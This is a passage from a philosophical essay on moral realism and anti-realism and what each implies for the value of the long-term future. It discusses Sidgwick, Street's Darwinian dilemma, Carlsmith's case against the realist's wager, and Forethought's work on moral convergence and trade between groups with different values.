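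Worsnip, in *Explanatory Indispensability and Deliberative Indispensability*, disputes the comparison. Needing electrons to explain our evidence is a sign that they exist, but we might need a false belief in order to deliberate. Perhaps nobody can make a decision without believing in free will, yet we might not have it. Kelley's *Zetetic Indispensability and Epistemic Justification* argues from inquiry instead, claiming that creatures like us have to believe in normative facts to inquire successfully. An anti-realist can also accept that deliberation needs better and worse answers, and say that the would-be doctor is looking for the one that best fits what they care about. This may not satisfy someone who is trying to decide what to care about.

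### Sidgwick's axioms

None of these arguments tells us what is good. Realists who want to support the long-future argument need some particular moral truths, and many of them look to Sidgwick. He sought principles that anyone who reflected carefully would see to be true without further proof, and thought he had found a few:

- If an act is right for me, it is right for anyone else whose nature and circumstances are not importantly different.
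- A later part of my life matters as much as an earlier part, except insofar as it is less certain.
- One person's good matters no more than another's from the point of view of the universe, and a rational being should aim at the good of all.

Together, the last two support his equal concern for posterity.

Sidgwick was not satisfied, because egoism seemed just as rational to him and he could not show that people have more reason to promote everyone's good than their own. De Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, try to show that they do. They argue that evolution would have given our ancestors a bias towards themselves and their relatives, so we should distrust the feeling that such a bias is rational. Evolution would not have given them equal concern for all strangers. The ability to reason did help them survive, however, and reason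 can lead us to truths that have no survival value, as it does in higher mathematics.

Crisp (2025), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, an article named after theirs, replies that evolution would not have produced pure egoism either. It would have favoured people who cared about both themselves and their families, so a consistent egoist can also claim to have reasoned their way past evolution. Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and impartiality*, raises a more serious problem. If an evolutionary explanation discredits partiality, we also have to give up our conviction that suffering is bad, and if we can save that conviction, partiality may survive as well. Either way, appealing to evolution seems a poor way to decide between Sidgwick's principles.

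Roger Crisp does think egoism is less secure, for other reasons. He imagines one planet whose rational inhabitants throw away value for no reason, and another whose inhabitants put no special weight on their own good. Only the first group strikes him as irrational. He also defends a weaker principle of benevolence, on which there is a reason to produce the most happiness, other things being equal. He answers the objection that this could lead to injustice by imagining a choice between two acts that produce exactly the same injustice, one of which also produces more happiness. He thinks no reasonable person could deny that there is a reason to choose the act that produces more happiness.

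This is very persuasive because the principle is modest enough to allow rights, desert or family ties to outweigh happiness. The principle is most convincing when the same people exist in both outcomes. If one act produces more happiness only by creating extra people, anyone who accepts Narveson's idea that making happy people is neutral can deny that the act is better.

Sidgwick's own axioms leave the same gap. He accepted the total view, but someone who wants to maximise average happiness can also accept his axiom that each person's good is equally important. The axiom is about how to weigh one person's good against another's, so it doesn't settle whether it would be better for more people to exist.

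### What introspection shows about pleasure

The axioms also leave open what a person's good consists in. De Lazari-Radek and Singer defend hedonistic utilitarianism in *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014), and some other hedonists, including Neil Sinhababu, have tried to reach a similar view by introspection:

1. People's other ways of forming moral beliefs have led them to wildly conflicting conclusions, so we should not rely on them.
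2. Introspection is a reliable guide to what our own experiences are like.
3. When we attend to pleasure, we find that it is good, much as we find that the experience of looking at a lemon is bright.
4. So we know that pleasure is good, and we have no comparable knowledge that anything else is.

The argument appeals to realists because it doesn't require a special moral sense. If goodness is part of what pleasure feels like, anyone who has felt pleasure has already experienced goodness.

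The third step is the doubtful one. Introspection shows that pleasure feels good, but this may mean only that we like it, and an anti-realist can accept that. Even if the step is sound, it shows only that my own pleasure is good while I am having it. I don't feel strangers' pleasure, so I need something like Sidgwick's axiom to conclude that theirs is equally good. Introspection also doesn't show that two such pleasures are twice as good as one, or that a universe with more of them is better.

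People can learn from introspection that agony is bad at least as easily as they can learn that pleasure is good, and many find the badness of agony more obvious. But they cannot learn from introspection how much pleasure would make up for agony, because nobody experiences the exchange rate between the two. A hedonist who fears future torment more than they value future bliss could therefore accept every step of this argument and still reject the total view.

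### Disagreement and moral change

Anti-realists often argue that if there were moral facts, people would have made more progress towards agreeing about them. The objection is most serious if some disagreements are fundamental. Hassan, in *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence*, defines these as disagreements that would persist between people who are rational, open to new evidence and fully informed about the non-moral facts.

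Many moral disputes come from factual disagreement, self-interest, mistakes in reasoning or misunderstanding of the case being judged. People who disagree about fishing may really disagree about whether fish feel pain. A slave owner who stands to lose a fortune has a motive not to think too hard about slavery. Railton adds that nobody treats the existence of cultures that reject the scientific world view as evidence against scientific facts. But the philosopher J. L. Mackie argued that scientists usually disagree because they lack evidence. They tend to agree about what would settle the matter, while moral philosophers do not.

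Realists also point to disputes that people have largely settled. Michael Huemer, whose arguments Hassan examines, lists slavery, torture, colonisation and votes for women. Opinion on each has moved in the same direction in many countries. Huemer thinks the simplest explanation is that people noticed the truth, and that slavery, for example, ended because it was unjust.

Patrick Hassan accepts for the sake of argument that there has been such a trend, but doubts that reasoning caused it. People come to agree for many reasons that have nothing to do with truth. More and more people buy the same phones, for example, but nobody takes that as evidence of objective facts about phones. In an experiment by M. A. Sherif, people watching a spot of light in a dark room saw it move in very different ways, but their reports grew more alike once they had to give them in front of a group. From the seventh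 century, non-Muslims in Islamic states paid a special tax, which gave them a financial reason to convert.

It would be a strange coincidence if such unrelated pressures had pushed so many societies the same way. Hassan therefore looks for explanations of the whole trend, such as Friedrich Nietzsche's theory that equality appeals to people because it protects the weak, who are the majority. Shaun Nichols suggests that norms last longer if they fit our emotions. Hassan thinks the mere possibility of such explanations defeats the realist's argument. This doesn't follow, because a possible explanation can still be worse than the realist's. Nichols admits that there are too many good explanations and too little historical evidence to choose between them.

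Realists also differ on how the trend supports their view. Huemer thinks people recognised moral truths by reasoning, so it matters a great deal to him whether arguments changed their minds. Railton thinks moral facts make a difference through pressure from people whose interests others have ignored, so he could accept much of what Hassan says about power and interests without giving up realism.

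Nearly all these examples concern people who already existed and could protest, or whose allies could protest for them. They provide little evidence that people will agree about whether to create trillions of happy lives, or about how much bliss could make up for torment. Philosophers who disagree about population ethics know the same facts and impossibility theorems, and few of them stand to gain from a particular answer, so their disagreements are strong candidates for being fundamental, if any moral disagreements are.

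Parfit hoped that the main moral theories would turn out to agree. In *On What Matters* (2011) he argued that the best versions of Kant's theory, contractualism and rule consequentialism support the same principles. Kantians hold that we should follow the principles that everyone could rationally will to be universal laws, contractualists the principles that nobody could reasonably reject, and rule consequentialists the principles whose general acceptance would make things go best. Parfit compared the defenders of these theories to people climbing the same mountain on different sides.

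Some of Parfit's allies took a different route. De Lazari-Radek and Singer largely follow him on the objectivity of ethics but try to follow Sidgwick even more closely than he did, according to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews account of their book. Crisp thinks convergence looks as distant now as it did a century ago, and that philosophers who recognise their opponents as equally competent should suspend judgement. Even if Parfit's project succeeded, it would not settle what the best future is. Rule consequentialists need a view of the good before they can say which principles make things go best, and agreement about promises and killing doesn't provide one.

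### What philosophers think

In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 62% of respondents accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 26% anti-realism. On a more detailed question, 32% favoured naturalist realism and 27% non-naturalism. In comparable departments, support for realism rose from 56% in 2009 to 60% in 2020.

These figures show that realism is a mainstream view among philosophers who publish in English, but they are weaker evidence that it is true. Only 23% of invited philosophers completed the survey, and more than half of the respondents worked in the United States. Adjusting for gender and specialism lowers support for realism by only about two percentage points, but respondents may have differed from the other invited philosophers in ways nobody measured.

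It is also unclear whether philosophers' opinions are a reliable guide to the truth. In the same survey, 78% of philosophers of religion believed in God, compared with 17% of other philosophers. Believers are probably more inclined to take up the subject, though studying the arguments may have convinced some philosophers. People who think there are moral truths may likewise be more inclined to take up ethics.

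### Realism without the total view

Moral realism by itself does not support the total view or maximising. In the survey, 1,067 respondents favoured realism and 532 favoured consequentialism, so at least half of the realists did not favour consequentialism. A realist can believe it is an objective fact that we must keep our promises, that adding happy people does not make the world better, or that value has an upper limit.

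The realists who judge acts by their results disagree about which results matter. In Railton's theory, we should maximise the satisfaction of people's interests, but he does not assume that these all come down to a single good such as happiness. Boyd wants people to keep different goods in balance. He compares this to designing a car, where economy, comfort and performance can conflict, and a good engineer looks for ways to improve them together.

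## The case that value depends on those who value

Realists think people can be wrong about the best future in the way they can be wrong about the age of the Earth. Anti-realists deny this, but they disagree among themselves about what people are doing when they call a future good.

### Doing without independent values

J. L. Mackie began *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977) by denying that there are objective values. He thought ordinary moral claims presuppose such values, so people who call cruelty wrong are saying something false, just as people who describe God's wishes are saying something false if there is no God. This position is called error theory.

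Besides the argument from disagreement, Mackie relied on the argument from queerness. Suppose some children torture a cat for fun. We can find out that the cat is in pain and that the children enjoy it. According to non-naturalists, there is a further fact, that the children must not do it, and this fact gives them a reason to stop regardless of what they want. Mackie thought such a fact would be unlike anything else we know of. He argued that we would need a special faculty to detect it, and that non-naturalists would have to explain what connects it to the cat's pain.

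One reply, from Parfit, is that moral truths need no strange objects to make them true. *The despair of normative realism bot* calls this kind of move obscure and notes that one philosopher with a similar view describes the facts in question as "irreal". McPherson, in *Against Quietist Normative Realism*, objects that people can invent any number of codes, each with its own "ought", and that a realist has to explain what makes one of them correct, which this kind of move doesn't do.

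Expressivists avoid Mackie's problem by denying that moral claims describe anything. For Simon Blackburn, someone who calls torturing the cat wrong is expressing a kind of disapproval. For Allan Gibbard, they are expressing something closer to a plan about how to act and what to be angry about. This explains why moral opinions usually move people to act, but expressivists have a harder time explaining moral reasoning. You can believe that if lying is wrong, getting your little brother to lie is wrong too, without disapproving of lying at all. Expressivists have to say what attitude that "if" sentence expresses, and why adding that lying is wrong lets you conclude that getting your brother to lie is wrong. Gibbard replies that plans can be inconsistent with one another, as beliefs can. Philosophers still argue about whether this reply works for every kind of sentence.

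An expressivist can also say that torturing cats would be wrong even if everybody approved of it, because the expressivist disapproves of it in that case too. Blackburn calls his version quasi-realism because he aims to justify saying nearly everything a realist says.

Subjectivists think moral claims can be true, but that their truth depends on what people want. Most say that something is good, relative to you, if you would want it under better conditions, such as having all the facts, rather than if you want it now. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith illustrates the reason with Alfred, who wants his new puppy to be happy and doesn't know that it is a robot with no feelings. Alfred would stop wanting this if he knew. Dorsey says that idealising people's wants like this is a core part of subjectivism, though not in the form most subjectivists have in mind. A drawback of the view is that someone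 who would still want to create as much suffering as possible, however long they reflected, would not be making a mistake.

Christine Korsgaard, a follower of Kant, tries to avoid that consequence. She argues that anyone who acts for reasons has to value their own humanity, because it is the source of everything else they value, and that consistency then commits them to valuing everyone else's. This is a form of constructivism, the view that moral truths are whatever follows from the standpoint of someone who values things. If Korsgaard is right, all rational beings share some basic commitments even if there are no independent moral facts. Critics doubt the step from valuing one's own humanity to valuing everyone's, since a person could consistently do the first without the second.

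*A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (Street, 2006) describes a more modest constructivism. On this version, you have a reason to do something if you would still judge that you do after testing all your value judgements against one another. You can still be wrong, so someone who thinks outsiders deserve worse treatment, for example, is mistaken if that opinion conflicts with enough of their other values. But people who start from different values may end up with different reasons.

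### The Darwinian dilemma

Sharon Street's main aim in that article is to show that realism does not fit with what we know about evolution:

1. Natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value.
2. Realists have to say whether this influence had anything to do with the independent truth about value.
3. If it had nothing to do with the truth, our values are probably mostly wrong.
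4. If it did, our ancestors must have left more descendants because they could recognise the truth about value. But that is bad science, because a better explanation of our values does not mention such truths.
5. So a realist has to accept either sweeping scepticism or bad science.

The evidence for the first step is that people nearly everywhere think that they have reason to survive, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should return favours. We would expect natural selection to produce these values, and chimpanzees show simpler versions of them. If we had evolved like lions, men might feel they should kill other men's children. Street accepts that culture and reflection have also shaped our values, and says the argument depends on the evolutionary account being roughly right.

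Street illustrates the third step with someone who sets out for Bermuda and lets the wind and tides steer the boat. They might get there, but only by luck. A realist could reply that reflection can correct our course, as a compass would. Street answers that we can only test some of our values against others, so if evolution has distorted them all, the values we use as the test are distorted too.

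Parfit preferred the other option. He suggested that humans may have been selected for their ability to respond to reasons, as cheetahs were selected for speed and giraffes for long necks. Street treats this as a scientific hypothesis and compares it with a rival, that parents who thought they should care for their children did so, and therefore had more surviving descendants, whether or not the thought was true. The rival explanation is simpler. It also accounts for tendencies that many of us now reject, such as favouring our own group, which can hardly have spread because people saw that it was right. And it is easy to see why noticing a fire or a predator helps an animal survive, but harder to see why noticing a moral truth would, since moral truths pose no physical danger.

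Anti-realists can accept all of this. On their account, evolution gave us a starting set of attitudes, and what is valuable depends on those attitudes. So it is no coincidence that broken bones are bad and that evolution led us to think so. Street adds that the argument does not depend on Darwin, because any good causal explanation of our values that leaves out independent truths would raise the same problem.

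### What realists reply

A naturalist can say that moral facts are ordinary facts, which we could have evolved to notice. Street's answer depends on the kind of naturalist. Railton thinks, roughly, that a person's own good is what they would want themselves to want if fully informed. If that person's attitudes changed enough, a long life might stop being good for them, so Street counts his theory of a person's good as anti-realist and does not object to it. Other naturalists hold that goodness would be the same natural property whatever we valued. But they have to use their existing values to work out which property it is, and the dilemma applies to those values.

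David Enoch, a non-naturalist, agrees in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism* that realists must explain how we could know moral truths. His own explanation doesn't require evolution to have tracked them. Evolution pushed our ancestors to value survival and whatever helped them survive. If survival is at least somewhat good, many of their values would have been roughly correct, even though the truth about value did not cause them.

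This reply is weak because it assumes survival is good, which is one of the beliefs in doubt. Darwin imagined that if we had evolved like bees, mothers would think it a duty to kill their fertile daughters. Bees that could philosophise could assume that such killing was good and conclude that evolution had guided them well. Enoch can say that all justification is circular at some point, since we also have to use our senses to check that they are reliable. But the predators and fires we perceive help explain why our senses work, while on Enoch's account goodness does not help explain why we value what we do.

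Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, argues that the dilemma gives realists nothing new to worry about. He takes a single normative claim, such as that pleasure is good, and argues that realists have a tenable answer whether it is true or false. If pleasure really is good, then evolution happened to push us in the right direction, and if it isn't, realists should admit that many of our values are wrong. This is a fair defence of realism as a theory, but it is less helpful to someone who wants to know whether pleasure is good before filling a galaxy with it.

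Other realists defend the scientific hypothesis itself. Artiga (2015) argues in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality* that the three main objections to the hypothesis are flawed. Another reply is that our ability to grasp moral truths is perhaps a by-product of some other ability, as our talent for astrophysics must be. Street answers that such a specialised ability is as unlikely as the human eye to have arisen by accident. Her answer would be a good one if we needed a special moral sense to grasp moral truths, but de Lazari-Radek and Singer think we need only the general ability to reason.

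According to *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011), a common response to Street is that her argument would also defeat realism about what we have reason to believe, a conclusion many people find absurd. Street is willing to accept that conclusion, and says in a note that she thinks her dilemma extends to reasons for belief.

### Pain and impartial benevolence

Pain looks like the realist's strongest example, since agony seems bad whatever anyone thinks about it. Street asks what makes a sensation painful. Some patients report that certain drugs leave the sensation unchanged but stop them minding it. Another drug might make a patient enjoy the sensation. If it still counted as pain, it would be odd to insist that the patient had a reason to stop it. If it no longer counted as pain, then disliking a sensation is part of what makes it pain, and its badness depends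 on the patient's attitude.

Realists can accept most of this. When they say that agony is bad independently of our attitudes, they may mean only that its badness does not depend on our opinions or considered judgements. If a creature hates what it is feeling, its agony can be bad even if it has no opinion about value. On that definition, Street's argument about pain does not refute realism. The definition also makes the two sides' positions on pain very similar, although they would still disagree about whether one creature's agony gives everyone else a reason to act.

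De Lazari-Radek and Singer think everyone has such a reason, and that Street's argument doesn't undermine the principle behind it. Crisp explains that they follow Sidgwick, who replied that Darwin's example of the bees might cast doubt on common-sense rules but not on a principle as abstract as utilitarianism. If reason alone can show that everyone's good counts equally, we should expect rational beings to agree on this, as they do on arithmetic. As evidence of such agreement, De Lazari-Radek and Singer cite thinkers from the Jewish, Christian, Confucian, Buddhist and Hindu traditions. Crisp replies that these traditions mostly base what we owe others on roles and reciprocity, which is very different from utilitarianism. An egoist could also point out that many of these traditions allow some self-love.

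Kahane's objection that an evolutionary argument against partiality would also discredit our belief that suffering is bad is more serious here. The principle doesn't specify what anyone's good consists in, so we could know that we must count everyone's good equally and have no idea what is good for them. De Lazari-Radek and Singer reply that if this doubt applies to every theory of wellbeing, it doesn't favour any of them over the others. Kahane compares them to members of a cult who disagree about what makes their leader great. If the members learn that they admire him only because someone brainwashed them, they should stop believing that he is great, not just keep arguing about why.

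Kahane also stresses that discrediting the origin of a belief does not show that the belief is false. Street's dilemma therefore allows that there may be independent truths about value that we cannot know. But it threatens the confidence of anyone who says that a trillion blissful lives would be objectively better than a billion rich ones and can defend this only by appealing to what seems obvious to humans.

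### Which reflection counts

If value depends on what people would want after ideal reflection, then ideal reflection has to be defined. Realists can define it as whatever leads to the truth. Carlsmith, who is sympathetic to subjectivism, points out that subjectivists cannot do this, because on their view the result of the reflection determines what is valuable.

He imagines giving himself full information. No human brain could hold it all, so the fully informed Joe has a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing off tiny machines. He can't explain why in terms Joe would understand, except that it is a bit like happiness, though probably not conscious. Joe could create that world or one full of puppies playing in the grass, and galaxy Joe says that choosing the puppies would be a terrible mistake. It is hard to say whether galaxy Joe has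 seen something precious or has become a different person.

The same difficulty arises with smaller changes. Suppose a novel that contains no false statements turns most of its readers into egoists, and an altruist learns that it would change them in the same way. Whether egoism is right for this person then depends on whether ideal reflection includes reading the book. Its readers would say that it opened their eyes, while everyone else would call it brainwashing. The values someone ends up with may also depend on the order in which they read books or meet people, even if they eventually read everything and meet everyone.

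One could let each person's present attitudes decide how they should reflect, but people are often as unsure about how to reflect as they are about what to value, and some would choose a method that protected their prejudices from new evidence. It is circular to reply that they wouldn't choose that method if they had thought about it properly, because the method is supposed to settle what thinking properly involves. A method can also approve of itself too easily. Someone who could brainwash a person into caring only about paperclips could probably make that person grateful for the change. Adding more checks doesn't help much, because there is no obvious place to stop. If ten copies of a person thinking for a thousand years would be good, a hundred copies thinking for a million years would presumably be better.

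This may matter less than it seems, because reflection can rule out a great deal even if it doesn't produce a single answer. The word "bald" is vague but still useful, and some people are clearly bald. Similarly, Carlsmith can imagine hardly any version of himself that spends its life eating as many bricks as possible or torturing cats. But the choices that matter most for the far future are the ones where reflective people seem likely to differ, such as whether the patterns of light are worth more than the puppies.

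Carlsmith concludes that subjectivists should stop treating their idealised selves as authorities. They can still take advice from those selves, but at some point they have to choose what to care about, and no further fact will determine that choice.

This makes moral uncertainty harder to understand. *Realism and Rationality* argues that a committed anti-realist can't be uncertain about moral facts, since they think there are none. Subjectivists have a partial answer, because they can be uncertain about what they would want after reflecting. If every reasonable method of reflection would lead them to the total view, they can be right or wrong about that now. But if half the methods would lead to the total view and half to a view that gives priority to suffering, a 50% credence in each would not reflect ignorance of any fact. They could still divide their resources equally between the two,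 but as a compromise between views they could come to hold.

### Betting on realism

Some philosophers think we should act as if realism were true even if it probably isn't. In *Rejecting Ethical Deflationism* (2006), Jacob Ross argued that we can set aside theories on which all our options are equally good, because if such a theory is true, we lose nothing by acting on a different one. The realist's wager applies this reasoning to realism. If nothing matters unless realism is true, only the possibility that it is true should affect what we do.

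Carlsmith answers this in *Against the Normative Realist's Wager* by imagining an angel called Martha, who knows whether non-naturalist realism is true. She offers you a deal. If it is true, you get $100. If it is false, she burns you, your family and a hundred innocent children alive. Suppose you think there is a 1% chance that it is true and a 99% chance that nothing matters. By the logic of the wager, the deal is worth

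0.01 × $100 + 0.99 × 0 = $1,

so you should take it, although there is a 99% chance that over a hundred people will burn to death.

Almost everyone would refuse. One explanation is that nobody is really certain that things could matter only if non-naturalist realism were true. Suppose you assign a 10% probability to non-naturalist realism, 1% to the view that things matter in a purely natural world, and 89% to the view that nothing matters. Martha now offers you a choice of two buttons.

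| Button | Chance of saving anyone | Expected lives saved | Expected lives saved in worlds where things matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red: saves one person if non-naturalist realism is true | 10% | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Blue: saves nine people if it is false | 90% | 8.1 | 0.09 |

Someone who follows the wager presses the red button and gives up a 90% chance of saving nine people. If they also think everything matters ten times as much under non-naturalist realism, they should press it even if the blue button would save 99. Anyone who adds weight in this way should probably give even more weight to divine commands, and more still to any invented god whose commands matter enough. The wager then leads to the same fanaticism as other bets on tiny chances of enormous value.

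Raising your credence in the middle view would help, but Carlsmith doesn't think you should have to. Nihilism, the view that nothing matters, doesn't imply that you ought to feel any particular way about anything, so it doesn't require you to be indifferent to burning children. Suppose a judge asks representatives of the different possible worlds whether they *should* take a deal that pays $100 if nihilism is false and burns the children if it is true. The nihilist world's representative has no objection, since that world has no "shoulds". But if the judge asks what each of them *wants*, that representative begs the judge to refuse. Carlsmith sees no good reason for the judge to ask only the first question.

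A realist can object that if nothing counts in favour of anything, then wanting to free a deer from barbed wire gives a person no more reason to free it than to read *Hamlet*. That may be true, but a person who wants to free the deer will usually do so even without such a reason.

In *If Nothing Matters*, Kahane argues that coming to believe in nihilism would destroy our beliefs about what is valuable, and that much of our concern for things would disappear with them. If nothing is bad, this loss wouldn't be bad, but it also wouldn't be true that we should carry on as before. Plenty of people who call themselves nihilists love their families, which is some evidence against him, though perhaps they have never fully believed in nihilism. If Kahane is right, Carlsmith's nihilist representative might not beg the judge for anything. But someone who currently cares about the children doesn't need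 to ignore that concern just because they might lose it by changing their mind about metaethics.

Ross's argument also faces a technical problem. It works most simply if every option has the same value under nihilism, such as zero. But a nihilist thinks options have no value at all, not even zero, and it isn't clear how to include a missing value in an average. MacAskill has pointed out that if the average is undefined, even a slight credence in nihilism could make every expected value undefined.

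None of this would matter much if the wager applied only to bargains with angels. But it can also change how much weight people give to different views of the good. Suppose you think realism has a 10% chance of being true. If it is, you think the total view is 80% likely to be correct, and if it isn't, you would give the total view a weight of only 20%. Its overall weight should be

0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 26%,

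but someone who follows the wager will use 80%. Carlsmith notes that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky once accepted a version of the wager, and that it led him to want superhuman AI as soon as possible. Yudkowsky later came to think this was a serious mistake.

### Caring about the future anyway

Parents save for their children's education without first proving that their children's lives have independent value. Similarly, anti-realists who want people to be free and happy a thousand years from now have a reason, by their own standards, to help prevent the pandemics and wars that would stop this. They can also care equally about people living at different times. If someone cares only about the present, anti-realists can look for a factual mistake or a conflict with that person's other values. If they find neither, they can't say that the person has overlooked a moral fact.

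Anti-realism may weaken the arithmetic behind strong longtermism. Hardly anyone cares a trillion times as much about 10^24 lives as about 10^12. A realist can say that our feelings understate the true value of those lives. A subjectivist can say this only if people would care in proportion to the numbers after reflecting, and some might not. For those people, a bounded view could accurately describe what they value.

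Anti-realism doesn't imply that nobody should impose their values on the future, because that is itself a moral claim. Someone who wants to fill the galaxy with bliss, whatever anyone else wants, need not be making a mistake by their own standards. But anti-realists can say that most of us care about other people's wishes and want our descendants to be able to make up their own minds. They can add that none of us knows what we would want after more thought, so fixing the future according to today's values could go badly even by our own standards. Carlsmith thinks that reaching a wiser and more capable civilisation, which could work these questions out better than we can, looks like a good aim on most views about the nature of value.

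This argument for restraint is strongest for people who are unsure what they value. Someone convinced that no amount of happiness can make up for torment has something to lose by leaving the question open, because later generations might decide that it can. If they hold back anyway, it must be because they also care about other people having a say.

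## Whether future people would agree, or could bargain

Leaving these questions to later generations makes sense only if they will handle them better than we would. They might all come to see what is worth doing and then do it. Failing that, people with different values might strike a deal that gives everyone most of what they want. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, examines both possibilities. Their paper *No Easy Eutopia* argues that few likely futures come close to the best possible one. A near-best future could still be likely, though, because people can deliberately aim for it. Almost no way of shaping metal produces a machine that flies, but people have built thousands of aeroplanes because they wanted to fly and worked out how.

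To reach a near-best future by agreement, most people with power would have to reach the right view of the good and want to act on it. They would have to want to do whatever is best, because someone who cares only about helping the poor will carry on even after learning that something else matters more. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) think such convergence is unlikely, but they report in *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, a summary of the essay, that a surprising number of people would expect a good chance of a near-best future even if one person ruled the world.

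### Agreement and progress so far

Nearly everyone values health, wealth and freedom, but these are useful for almost any aim, so this agreement is weak evidence about what people would do with a galaxy. People also have reasons to conform. The Mormon Church defended polygamy until the US government put intense pressure on it. In 1890 its president announced a revelation against the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of it.

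Another reason to doubt that future people would agree is that people have done very little moral reflection so far. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare reflection to a walk. Two people who set out from the same spot and walk ten metres will still be close together, but after 100 miles they could be very far apart. They also describe reflection as partly random wandering. If it were entirely random, the expected distance between two people would grow with the square root of time, so walking 16,000 times as far would leave them about 127 times as far apart. Both versions assume that nothing pulls the walkers in the same direction, and people who expect convergence would deny that.

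Past moral progress looks like evidence of such a pull. Opposition to slavery has spread, and most dictatorships now at least pretend to be democracies. But Forethought points out that we were bound to approve of a trend that ended with our own values. The trend may also have causes that won't last. Liberal ideas may have spread because of who won the Second World War and the Cold War. Or industrial economies may reward equality, in which case the trend could stop once AI does most of the work.

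People can also easily overlook how things have become worse by the standards of a particular moral view. If American women had kept having at least four children each, the United States would now have over a billion people, so someone who accepts the total view could count smaller families as an enormous loss. Factory farms did not exist in 1900 and now slaughter more than 70 billion land animals a year. Chickens can't protest the way the victims of many earlier wrongs did, and neither could digital minds designed never to complain.

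### Better advice and more money

Bostrom once compared our best philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs, because they can barely do philosophy at all. AI systems might do it well. They could correct factual mistakes and show people where millions of years of careful thought would lead them. Forethought accepts this but doubts that people would act on the results. Suppose you want to buy your partner a birthday present, and your AI adviser tells you that after long reflection you would see no reason to put your partner's interests above a stranger's. You would probably still buy the present. Similarly, politicians choose advisers to help them pursue their aims, not to question those aims.

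People who do want to follow the argument wherever it leads may be more likely to agree. A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a 2026 post about a later Forethought paper, pointed to theorems implying that people who share their evidence should end up with similar beliefs. If everyone wants to do whatever is best and is unsure what that is, sharing evidence should make their aims more similar too. Sharing evidence would not help if one person simply wants to help chickens and another wants to help cows. The standard theorems also assume that people have the same prior probabilities, which people who disagree about population ethics may well not have.

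Wealth might make people more altruistic. Suppose someone spends *s* dollars a year on themselves and gives away *g*, and their satisfaction is

ln(*s*) + *g*/1,000,000.

Suppose that once people spend $1 million a year on themselves, another dollar satisfies them more if they give it away. They would then give away nothing on an income of $100,000 and 99.9% of an income of $1 billion. Real billionaires give far less. They own about $16 trillion, which might earn $800 billion a year, and they give away around $50 billion, or 6% of that income. Forethought adds that some selfish wants may have no limit, such as a desire to collect galaxies. Great wealth would also let people with misguided ideals pursue them on a vast scale.

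Patient altruists might still win by saving. If they own 1% of the world's wealth and their share grows one percentage point a year faster than everyone else's wealth, they will own half of the total after about 460 years. This won't help if people make the most important decisions before then, and selfish or misguided people can also save patiently.

Future people might create a world full of value without aiming at the good, just by pursuing their own happiness, as Adam Smith's baker feeds the town out of self-interest. This could work if hedonism is true and people can recognise the best experiences by having them. But nobody gains personally from the happiness of extra people they could create, and someone who wants servants might gain from creating beings with bad lives.

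### If there is a moral truth, and if there isn't

MacAskill and Moorhouse also offer a more general argument against convergence:

1. If moral realism is true, the correct view is probably very strange by human standards. People might avoid learning it, or learn it and not care.
2. If moral realism is false, too many questions are left open for different people to answer them all in the same way.
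3. Either way, we should not expect most people to agree on the best future and pursue it.

They consider two accounts of moral belief for the first step. If believing that something is wrong necessarily gives you some motive to avoid it, people who like their lives as they are have a reason not to listen. Many of us already dislike lectures about how much to give to charity. If moral belief doesn't necessarily motivate, everyone could accept the truth and carry on as before.

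This step is weaker than the second, because the truth might not be strange. On Boyd's and Railton's theories, moral facts depend on the needs and interests of people and other creatures, so they should be fairly familiar. *Should we expect moral convergence?*, an unsigned working draft, gives a reason to expect a strange truth on other versions of realism. Bees or lobsters that had evolved high intelligence would have very different preferences from ours, and it would be remarkable luck if apes had started close enough to the truth. But the draft also describes a way the truth could attract everyone. If having certain experiences lets you see that they are good, anyone who wants to do right and tries enough experiences should reach the same view. The draft's author likes this theory but thinks it is almost certainly wrong. Even if it were right, people might never try the unusual state of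 matter that produced experiences 100 times better than any others.

It would also be hard to avoid the truth for ever. A person can skip one lecture on charity, but a whole civilisation would have to avoid an argument for millions of years without knowing quite where it led. So the first step shows that realism does not guarantee agreement, not that agreement is unlikely.

The second step is stronger. Ideal reflection might bring people's values closer together, but it would still leave much open. Two people who both arrive at classical utilitarianism through reflection would still have to agree on exactly what pleasure is, which kinds of brain or computer produce it most efficiently, and which of countless experiences that nobody has ever had is the best. Forethought calls such open questions "free parameters". The choice of how to reflect adds more of them. Shared human nature might lead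 people to roughly similar answers, but two people who each want to fill galaxies with the one best experience would need exactly the same answer to agree.

Philosophers who define value by ideal reflection disagree about whether such reflection would lead people to agree. According to *Should we expect moral convergence?*, Michael Smith is somewhat confident that fully rational people would come to want the same things, while David Sobel doubts it and accepts that value may differ from person to person.

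An anti-realist can also reply that exact agreement matters only to people with fussy views. MacAskill thinks that if there is nothing for different people to converge on, his own values after reflection would probably be closer to common sense and less concerned with how we use the cosmos. In that case, a happy and free Milky Way might give him nearly everything he wants, and he wouldn't need anyone else to share his exact idea of pleasure. The second step is therefore a serious problem mainly for anti-realists who want every galaxy used in the best way.

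Many people think humans would agree after enough thought but aliens and AI systems wouldn't. Forethought finds this middle position less plausible than either extreme. A decisive argument, or anything else powerful enough to bring billions of different humans to one precise answer, should bring other thinking beings to it too.

### Dividing the galaxies

People who never agree can still make deals. If Annie cares about recycling and Bob cares about litter, Bob can start recycling in return for Annie not dropping litter any more, and both will think the world is better for it. Toby Ord calls this moral trade.

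Trade could achieve far more in space. Suppose most people want common-sense utopia and a minority want as much happiness as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and leave the other 20 billion or so reachable galaxies to the minority, giving each side almost everything it wants. This could work even if the minority started with only 1% of every galaxy, because it could trade its share of the Milky Way for distant galaxies the majority has no use for. MacAskill and Moorhouse think such a deal is the most likely way to reach a near-best future. They expect AI to help by finding possible deals, making negotiation easier and making contracts that nobody can break.

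The deal works because the majority stops wanting more galaxies after the first, but two groups with linear views would both want every galaxy. Suppose two such groups each control half the galaxies, and one values only bliss while the other values only wisdom.

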